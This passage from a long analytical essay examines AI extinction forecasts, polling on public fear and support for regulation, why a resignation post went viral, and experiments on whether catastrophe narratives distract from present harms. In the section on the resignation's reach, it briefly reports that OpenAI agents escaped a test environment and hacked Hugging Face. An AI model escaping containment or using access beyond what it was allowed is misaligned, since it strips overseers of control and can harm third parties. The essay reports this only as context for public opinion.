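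Experts have continued to underestimate the speed of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research group METR reported that a model had already reached 3.1 hours. The panel thinks rapid progress makes a disaster about five times as likely as slow progress does. If its members underestimate speed, by their own reasoning they may also underestimate the danger, which is the opposite of the bias Narayanan and Kapoor suspect.

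### A rule that cuts the risk by a tenth

Suppose a rule would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is 10%, the rule removes one percentage point and, with eight billion people alive, saves 80 million lives on average. If the risk is 0.1%, the rule removes a hundredth of a percentage point and saves 800,000 lives on average. Either number would be enormous for an ordinary safety law, so the decision depends on what the rule costs.

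Suppose a government imposes a long pause on AI development, and five million people die because new medicines are delayed. The pause is well worth it if p(doom) is 10% and a terrible mistake if it is 0.1%. The break-even point is about 0.6%, which is above the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament and below the AI experts'. To base its decision on this calculation, the government would have to know which group to believe, and the groups still disagreed after months of debate.

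The figure of a tenth is also a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. If a pause moved training to less careful laboratories and raised the risk by a tenth, a higher p(doom) would strengthen the case against the pause. Policymakers therefore need to know whether a pause would raise or lower the risk before they need to know the size of p(doom), and surveys of p(doom) don't measure that.

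Most of these surveys also leave unclear what respondents assume governments will do. A commenter on the essay used asteroids to illustrate the problem. If everyone expects engineers to deflect any large asteroid, the forecast risk is close to zero, but it would be foolish to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. Legislators need one estimate of the risk with the rule and another without it. Williams at least states that his 70% estimate assumes no regulation, though he would still have to say how far regulation would lower it.

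The case for a pause, a ban on superintelligence or a ban on models that anyone can download depends heavily on the estimated probability of catastrophe, because these policies are expensive and take things away from people who have done nothing wrong. The case for a treaty that governments would enforce by destroying data centres also depends heavily on it. The case for pre-release approval depends on it less. A few weeks of testing could be worthwhile if the probability were 0.1%, but a delay of several years would be justified only by a much larger one.

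Other measures are worth having at either figure because they also guard against smaller disasters. These include incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, better security against theft of models, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Panel members most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Lawmakers can address both without taking a view on extinction. Likewise, rules for AI that reads chest scans are equally useful whether p(doom) is 10% or zero.

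Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if existential risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay asked whether the policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. Incident reporting easily meets the first standard but may not meet the second, because even a well-kept register of incidents would be a very small response to a 10% risk within a decade.

### What uncertainty permits

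The same commenter gave the most common reply to the argument from unreliability, which is that if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify 0.01% either. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would increase the risk is also a forecast without a reference class. Their proposal in *AI as Normal Technology* to rely on stronger defences instead of restrictions also depends on an uncertain prediction about how AI will develop.

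I think this reply succeeds against anyone who treats the forecasts' unreliability as evidence that AI is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid that mistake. They argue that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that principle can hold even if we know nothing about the risk. The forecasters can object that the principle gives developers freedom but leaves everyone else exposed to whatever the developers build, when everyone else's consent matters too.

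Governments also act on risks that nobody can quantify. The US State Department staffs a centre around the clock to exchange messages with other governments and prevent nuclear war by miscalculation, although nobody can calculate the chance of such a war. The centre restricts no one, so it is easier to justify than regulation. But in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health did restrict experiments that combined genes from different species. Its rules required containment and prohibited some experiments, even though the danger was hypothetical and no one had a credible figure for it. The agency gradually relaxed the rules as experience accumulated. They are a reasonable precedent for controls on frontier models that officials can loosen later, but a weaker one for a permanent ban. The comparison is also limited because genetic experiments in 1976 were a much smaller business than AI is now.

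### Revised dates

Narayanan and Kapoor are more favourable to forecasts of AI milestones, because these can eventually be checked against what happens. But forecasters who revise a predicted date can seem to have broken a promise.

Kokotajlo's dates for AI that matches top human experts have changed a great deal. According to the AI Futures Project's reconstruction, his median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. By January 2026, when newspapers reported a delay, it had moved later, to the end of 2030, a small change compared with the earlier shift of four decades in the opposite direction. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved faster than expected at writing software. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a legislator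 would be unwise to write a law that works only if one of these medians is right.

The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, though it published the misses along with the hits. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace, or 75 to 84% with a different averaging method. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but the best score on a standard programming test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario. By August the estimate of the overall pace had risen, but as far as the project could tell, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario had predicted by mid-2026.

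In August the project also made its forecasts harder to refute. Its dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible and that governments do not slow it down. This is sensible, because otherwise a warning that prompted governments to act could make a good forecast look wrong. But if governments do slow AI down and the dates pass, sceptics and believers will both be able to say they were right.

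Anthropic has made a shorter-term forecast, predicting powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%. It used its own definition because Anthropic's wording was too imprecise to check.

Nobody seems to have measured whether revisions like these reduce trust. That would take a survey that asked the same people about the forecasters before and after a change of date, or an experiment that told only some participants about the change. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, so January's headlines had not made him unwelcome in Congress. But the senators may have invited him because of that month's warnings, whatever they thought of his dates. The year in the scenario's title also hasn't arrived yet, and a date that passes without incident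 may reduce trust more than a revision made beforehand.

### What survival can show

If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. Continued survival can make such a forecast less credible, but only slowly if the probability is modest. Hubinger's forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade implies a 90% chance that humanity survives the decade, so survival until 2036 would not prove him wrong.

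Suppose a senator thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right, one who puts the chance of AI catastrophe over the decade at 10% and one who puts it at 0.1%. If everyone is still alive when the decade ends, the senator's confidence in the more worried forecaster should fall from 50% to about 47%. If the senator instead started with equal confidence in Williams's forecast of 70% and the 0.1% forecast, three years of survival with no regulation or slowdown should cut confidence in Williams's forecast from 50% to less than 25%.

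Modest forecasts become easier to test when people repeat them. If Christiano were to put the coming year's risk at 10% every year for twenty years, his forecasts would together imply only a 12% chance of humanity lasting that long.

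## Do the warnings change what the public believes and wants?

A senator who can't tell which forecaster is right can still find out what voters think. Bengio hopes that warnings will make voters demand controls, while Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors fear that they will. Before a warning can affect a vote in Congress this way, people have to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, consider that risk important compared with issues like prices, healthcare or immigration (pollsters call this salience), and want a policy that could be written into a bill.

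Believing in a danger, voting on it, and wanting regulation don't always go together. Most people would agree that a large asteroid could destroy a city, but almost nobody chooses a senator for that reason. Someone can also want AI companies to test their products because testing sounds sensible, without having thought about extinction.

### Belief in the danger since 2023

During more than three years of open letters, resignations and books warning of AI catastrophe, concern about AI ending humanity rose 19 points among American liberals and barely changed among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figures for the same question were 61% and 44%.

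A comparison over three years can't isolate the effect of Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026, but earlier YouGov surveys help to date the rise. YouGov (2025) found that 37% of all Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race in March 2025 and 43% in late June. So two years after the pause letter, concern was probably no higher than in 2023, and most of the increase among liberals probably came later.

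Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027* between those two surveys, but the six-point rise in fear of extinction seems to be part of a wider growth in pessimism about AI. The share of Americans who expected AI to be bad for society went from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March and 47% in June. More people also said they were very concerned about deepfakes and about dependence on technology, and a scenario about superintelligence is unlikely to have made people worry more about deepfakes. The June survey had 1,112 respondents and a margin of error of about four points, so if the March survey was similar, sampling error alone could account for nearly all of the six points.

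The split between liberals and conservatives is harder to explain by the warnings alone, since both groups could hear them. Each group may have followed the politicians it trusts. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) noted that President Trump has dismissed the warnings about existential risk and treats AI as an economic priority. Conservatives who trust him therefore have a reason to discount what Hinton says. Liberals may also have turned against AI companies for other reasons and become more willing to believe the worst about the companies' products.

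Democrats and Republicans differ more in how concerned they are about AI than in whether they are concerned at all. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March 2026 that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI in general, a gap of 21 points. Including those who were somewhat concerned, the figures were 89% and 78%. In the days after Coxon's post, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, a gap of 24 points. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the September warnings suddenly divided the parties.

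Several pollsters surveyed the public that month. In Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, conducted from 13 to 15 September, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune. (The polling firm, Public First of London, is not the American campaign group Public First Action.) Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has the same title as its March poll. It found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings, but worry may have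 been growing there before then.

These figures are high, but most have no earlier result to compare them with, so they can't show a change. Quinnipiac did repeat one question. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September. Opinion therefore barely changed during the six months that included the most widely seen warning yet. Someone who has just started to fear extinction might still find a chatbot useful for homework, so this doesn't prove that belief in catastrophe stayed the same. It does suggest that the fear didn't spread to people's view of the AI they use every day.

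In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Most of the forecasters in this debate became known for warning about the second danger. A voter who fears criminals and hostile governments may support the same testing law as Christiano, but would have less reason to support a halt that left today's models available to everyone.

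### How much depends on the question

Between 17% and 73% of Americans believe in the danger, depending on the wording. Quinnipiac's 73% includes people who are only somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and who may still think it very unlikely. Politico's often-quoted "two-thirds" is 63%, which falls to 37% without those who chose "moderate" and to 17% if only those who chose "almost certain" are counted. In a June poll by the magazine The Argument, 27% thought extinction by AI likely.

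Headlines can exaggerate these answers further. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) based its headline on the Politico poll, which asked people how large the risk was, not how frightened they were. People can give extinction a high probability and hardly worry about it day to day, as the Rethink Priorities poll of June 2023 showed.

Rethink Priorities also got very different results from two polls of Americans taken within two months of each other. In April 2023, respondents chose from a scale of words, and about 66% said that AI was "not at all likely" to cause human extinction. In June, respondents had to give a percentage, and the median was 15%. Jamie E and Moss (2023), who ran the polls, write in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* that such answers are probably very sensitive to how a pollster asks. The periods differed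 too, since the April poll asked about the next 10 and 50 years and the June poll about the years up to 2100. But it's hard to believe that the typical American went from "not at all likely" to 15% in seven weeks. More likely, many people have no settled probability in mind and produce one when a survey requires it.

Even polls that use the same sentence can get different results. In June 2023, Jamie E and Moss found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. A month later, 70% of voters agreed with it in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024. The three surveys questioned different groups and may have offered different answer options.

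Answers about the pace of development depend even more on wording, because the question also sets the alternative to a pause. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) offered an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that contrasted a careful approach with a race with China. Politico's question described AI as already "good enough", and Quinnipiac's had four possible answers.

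| Poll | What respondents could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause, pending proof of safety | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Fox News, in Balara, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 for care, 2 in 10 for speed |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | A pause to reduce risks, or continued development for its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
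| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping until experts can evaluate safety, and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

Politico's poll had no option for slower AI development, so respondents who wanted that had to pick a pause, pick full speed or decline to answer. Quinnipiac offered a middle option, and it was the most popular answer. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A campaigner who cites the 48% as support for a ban is therefore overreading it, and so is an AI company that cites the 30% as evidence that people are content, because 77% in that poll wanted AI companies to stop or slow down.

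The Future of Life Institute's survey shows that people hold these preferences loosely. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third supported both policies, which can't be in force at the same time. They probably wanted more caution without having a particular policy in mind.

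### Support for regulation before and after September

Most Americans wanted more regulation well before Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac found in March that 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that majorities across the political spectrum held the same opinion.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has the most detailed figures from before the September warnings. The institute polled 1,007 likely voters in June, and they preferred mandatory safety and security standards for advanced AI to every alternative it offered. Overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal it tested. When asked about human control, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, as did 83% of Republicans, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans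 until they can show that people can control it.

An advocacy group wrote those questions and asked people to agree or disagree with statements that mentioned no drawback. People have little reason to object to an off switch in the abstract. Quinnipiac included a drawback in September, when it asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes while 9% said no. Voters might feel differently about a particular bill after opponents told them that it would raise prices or help China, but with a margin that large, many could change their minds and a majority would still be in favor.

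Support was already near its ceiling in June, so the September warnings could hardly have raised it much. This counts against the forecasters' argument that legislators do nothing until voters demand controls, since by this measure voters had been demanding them for at least a year. It counts equally against the claim that fear of extinction created the demand. In March, people also had firm opinions about uses of AI that have nothing to do with extinction. When Quinnipiac asked them to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, only 3% would rely on the tool alone, and 81% wanted a human involved as well. Asked about AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements, 38% wanted the federal government to ban them and 45% wanted it to require disclosure. A legislator could turn either answer into a sector-specific rule.

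Distrust of the companies probably explains some of this. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing, as Serazio and others suspect. Many people must therefore think an executive's warning is sincere without trusting the executive. That would make independent standards more appealing than voluntary promises. It also means that chief executives can't expect to earn much goodwill by being candid about the danger.

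### What happens when people hear the arguments

Polls taken months apart pick up everything that happened in between. A few studies come closer to measuring the effect of the warnings themselves.

The nearest thing to a natural experiment is a pair of polls from 2023. Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April and polled again on 2 and 3 June. Between the two polls, Hinton left Google and the Center for AI Safety released its statement. The share who worried in daily life about AI's effects "a little bit" or less fell from 71% to 68%. Jamie E and Moss estimate that a randomly chosen person from the June poll had about a 52% chance of being more worried than one from the April poll, where 50% would mean no difference. They could not rule out that nothing had changed.

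That is weak evidence of an effect, but it isn't strong evidence against one. The second poll began three days after the statement, and many respondents may not have heard of it. The question was also about worry over AI's bad effects in general, so if the statement raised people's estimates of the risk of extinction without changing their daily mood, the effect would not show up in this comparison.

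Everyone at the Harvard event in March 2026 heard the argument. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares published the results for the 89 people who answered the same survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%.

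The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the median moved up by one range. The average, which doesn't jump in this way, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

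So a long and personal presentation can persuade some newcomers, at least right after they hear it. But the audience was self-selected, some people may have felt pressure to give a higher answer, and Soares helped write up the study of his own talk. The study also had no comparison group that heard a different lecture, and no follow-up a month later. I'd put most weight on the finding that people who already knew the arguments barely changed their views, because a speaker wouldn't hope for that result.

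AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers, tested the effect of short written arguments, which are closer to what most people meet online. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main round, with 500 people, 65% gave the same answer, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3%.

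A smaller first round had the opposite result. It listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, but Soares was on stage to answer them. Coxon's readers could scroll down to both rebuttals and endorsements. If people are swayed this much by whichever side speaks last, a study that shows them only a warning will overstate the warning's effect in public debate.

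AI Impacts called the project "small and scrappy", and the result for its control argument suggests the data contain a lot of noise. As the control, some people read that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, presented as an argument that AI threatens humanity. Two of the real arguments did worse than the control at raising estimates.

The argument from expert opinion, that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, did worst. A commenter suggested that the experts' figure may have reassured respondents, because their own median estimate before reading anything was 11%.

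### Believing it without ranking it

The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still didn't put AI in their top two.

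About 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI as a top issue. Roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI that high, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The figures are approximate because of rounding, but the gap is small. One would expect people who think AI will probably end humanity to be far more likely than others to vote on the issue.

Some of these voters may not mean much by "likely", as the experiments with percentages suggest. Others may think the danger is decades away, or that no politician can do anything about it. Jain, who runs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical to people until they notice AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change fast. He compares it with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but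 they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022.

His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis will make AI an important issue to the public. That would be a serious problem for the forecasters, who want the law in place before the first disaster. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) supports the worry. It describes a message test with 1,063 respondents in which existential risk was the theme that mobilised them least.

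The Argument doesn't seem to have repeated its question since September, so nobody can say whether Coxon's post changed the 6% figure. An updated figure would be more useful to a legislator than most of the September polls. A doubling would have given politicians a reason to act even if no more voters believed in extinction. If the figure had stayed at 6%, a senator could have ignored the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned, with little risk of losing a seat.

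### Why one resignation reached so many people

Coxon's resignation post drew far more attention than two earlier ones. Lichtenberg compares its more than 100 million views within days with 6.1 million for Leike's post in May 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's in February 2026. By 13 September the count had reached 169 million, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). The differences between the three posts are far too large to be explained by how X counts views, but view counts include repeat views by the same user and don't measure whether people believed what they saw.

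Seniority can't explain it, because Leike and Sharma had each led safety research at their companies, whereas Coxon was a 27-year-old recent recruit who trained models. The message was not new either, though Coxon put it more bluntly than Leike or Sharma. Yudkowsky and Soares had been even blunter a year earlier, but they were not leaving an AI company.

Lichtenberg thinks the public had changed. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not yet a political issue. In February and March 2026, at about the time Sharma resigned, opinion on them shifted from a roughly even three-way split to majority opposition. In March, Quinnipiac found that Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community by 65% to 24%, and most opponents mentioned electricity costs. By September, other polls found local opposition of 71% or more. People who were already angry with AI companies over their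 electricity bills may have been more willing to listen when an employee accused one of those companies of gambling with their lives.

Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, also points to worries about jobs and the news that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. That incident gave people an example of what an out-of-control AI system might do. In this account, the forecast mostly gave a name to fears that people had picked up elsewhere.

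The employees' letter of July 2026 counts against this explanation. It came after opinion had turned against data centres and after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a test environment, and its signatories included some of the most senior people in the industry. Yet it drew far less reaction than Coxon did, though its mild wording may have been enough to lose most readers. A receptive public was probably necessary for Coxon's reach, but not sufficient.

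Paddo attributes the thread's reach to the replies. Colleagues had met earlier resignations with silence, but this time Hubinger and other Anthropic researchers publicly agreed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves reveal it once they see others doing so. That explanation fits Coxon's claim that executives hide their fears from the press. But Hubinger may have replied because the thread was already spreading, in which case his agreement prolonged its success but didn't start it. Coxon also had early help from the press. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and he gave more interviews the same day. The singer Sheryl Crow also told her followers to take him seriously.

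The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a less flattering explanation in 1999, which they called an availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. When someone repeats a warning, the danger comes to mind more easily and so seems more likely, which leads more people to repeat the warning. Some join in because they are persuaded, and others because they don't want to look careless or uninformed. Before long, nearly everyone seems to agree, though few have looked at the evidence.

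Kuran and Sunstein were interested in such cascades because they can produce laws. One of their examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built beside an old chemical dump. Frightening reports about it in the late 1970s helped bring about the federal law on cleaning up toxic sites, although Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of harm to residents was weak.

Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's 100 million views make him neither more nor less credible than Sharma, who had 1 million. Agreement among the people who shared Coxon's post may also be weak evidence, because some of them may have followed others. Similarly, a couple who choose a restaurant because they see ten people eating there may be relying on the judgement of the two who sat down first. But Hubinger and his colleagues work on the systems in question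 and had presumably formed their opinions long before September, so their agreement is evidence of what people inside the company believe.

Whether a post spreads can also depend on chance, such as the hour it appears, the algorithm or the first few accounts to share it. A warning almost identical to Coxon's might have gone unnoticed on another day, so an organisation that arranges another resignation may not repeat his success.

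If a cascade was at work, the beliefs recorded in the September polls may not last, because a belief that depends on repetition can weaken when the repetition stops. Politico's interviewers started five days after Coxon's post, when it was still in the news, and YouGov finished its poll on how serious AI's risks are within two weeks of the post. Asking the same questions in a month with little news about AI risk would give a senator a better idea of what voters will want when a bill comes to a vote.

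## Do the warnings crowd out concern about present harms?

Some bills that come to a vote will concern hiring software, chatbots or deepfakes, and voters who have spent a month hearing about extinction might care less about those issues. This is the distraction hypothesis applied to individuals. Researchers can test it fairly easily by giving some participants catastrophe forecasts to read and then asking all participants how concerned they are about other harms.

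### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported three such experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 people. Nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not pick a hypothesis to suit the data.

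Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate dangers to society, and another about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in shrillness.

In February, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a problem is with how much it would matter. In May, they instead asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In June, they asked all three questions.

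The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's answers. Hoes and Gilardi corrected the P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. A corrected P value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of a real effect.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Corrected P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
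| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

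The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most ratings of immediate harms also rose, but only one of those increases remained statistically significant after the correction.

The exception is the May experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. The drop was the largest change on any ten-point scale, and its p-value missed the conventional significance cutoff by 0.001. It did not reappear in June, when each participant rated every statement instead of one per category. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as May's is very unlikely, but a drop of 0.1 points remains possible.

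In June, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophes, and AI as more capable of causing them, regardless of which headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two as about equal. That is odd if they took extinction literally, and it suggests that many used the scale to mark each harm as serious without comparing the two.

### What the experiments could not detect

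All four groups had lived through the news of 2023, including the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which came out eight months before the first experiment. If that news had drawn people's concern away from present harms, it would have affected every group alike, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. The experiments measure the immediate effect of reading five more headlines. They can't show what years of such headlines do, or whether the effect lasts until the next day.

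Participants could also give every danger a high rating, up to ten points each, so they never had to choose between dangers as a committee does. The February and May surveys also asked people to rank the risks, which is closer to choosing, but the article's test of the distraction hypothesis relies on the separate ratings. The participants were volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Hoes and Gilardi balanced them for ideology and gender, but that does not make them representative of voters.

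Hoes's summary is more careful than the article's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense" of attention to present ones. The experiments support that and make it hard to argue that reading about extinction generally stops people worrying about bias or job losses, but they don't show whether the warnings affect what editors, officials and funders do.

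### Which messages make people want to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* made people choose between concerns about AI, which the headline experiments did not. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of 18 short messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

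Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract puts existential risk last "across all demographics", but 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six. People over 65 responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children.

The researchers aren't hostile to the forecasters. They count themselves among the people whom early warnings about AI moved to action, and they want laws against catastrophic risk, which makes their result more believable than if critics of the warnings had produced it. They offer three reasons for it:

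- People avoid thinking about their own deaths. Psychologists who work on terror management theory have found that a reminder of death makes people defend the beliefs they already hold, so a message that everyone will die may lead them to dismiss it.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to someone who expects next year to resemble this one.
- People take in information more readily when they can connect it to their own lives. Most people know someone who has lost a job, but nobody has met a superintelligence.

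All three come from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for them in the case of AI. Avoidance of death is the least convincing. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, though both involve mass death. The researchers also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that mobilised people, and attribute its success to the fact that many viewers remembered bombed cities. This makes the film's success consistent with the idea that people need a personal connection, but if people simply recoiled from death, the film should have failed anyway.

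*The As-If Machine* (2026) offers some newer support for the personal connection. It describes a system in which people write stories with an AI about how a policy risk might affect their own lives. In two preregistered experiments, distant risks felt closer to them afterwards. The paper cautions that a personal story can overshadow the politics, since accounts of single cases do not always change what people think of a whole system. Something similar happened in focus groups for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, where people cared a great deal about AI taking their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme that won the message test may still lead more people to retrain than to take political action.

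The test was also a forced choice, which shows only how messages did relative to each other, so one of the six themes had to come last even if all six moved people. It used only three messages about extinction, a small sample of what a campaigner could say. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message, about a chatbot therapist who made a user doubt reality. Without that message, the theme's average rose to about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A better-written warning about extinction might likewise have raised the average for existential risk.

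Coxon's resignation in September 2026 gave people a more widely read warning, and perhaps a better-written one. The size of Coxon's audience counts against the paper's strongest claim, made in a footnote, that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging" with existential risk.

It is weaker evidence against the ranking. The paper predicted that bold warnings would catch attention and that most people would then dismiss them, so a large audience fits that prediction. The protest that Coxon joined outside Anthropic was action, but on a far smaller scale. The survey messages also had no named employee behind them, and people who ignore a message about extinction may listen to a particular messenger. Repeating the test with the same 18 messages would show whether the events of September changed the ranking, and adding Coxon's name to some messages would show how much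 the messenger matters.

### What newspapers printed

Newspaper editors, unlike survey respondents, have to choose which risks to cover. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported some harm or risk from AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Articles could fall into several categories: about half (50.6%) covered harms to society such as job losses and election deepfakes, 32.9% covered legal harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and 7.24% covered existential risk.

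This doesn't prove that existential risk displaced nothing, because nobody knows what editors would have printed instead. But even if every article that mentioned extinction had displaced one on a present harm, present harms would still have kept most of the coverage. The sample consists of free articles in English, and OpenAI's GPT-4o classified the harms in them. When the researchers checked it against 1,060 harms they had classified themselves, it had put about 15% in an irrelevant category. An error of that size could change the 7% figure noticeably, but not bring it close to 50%.

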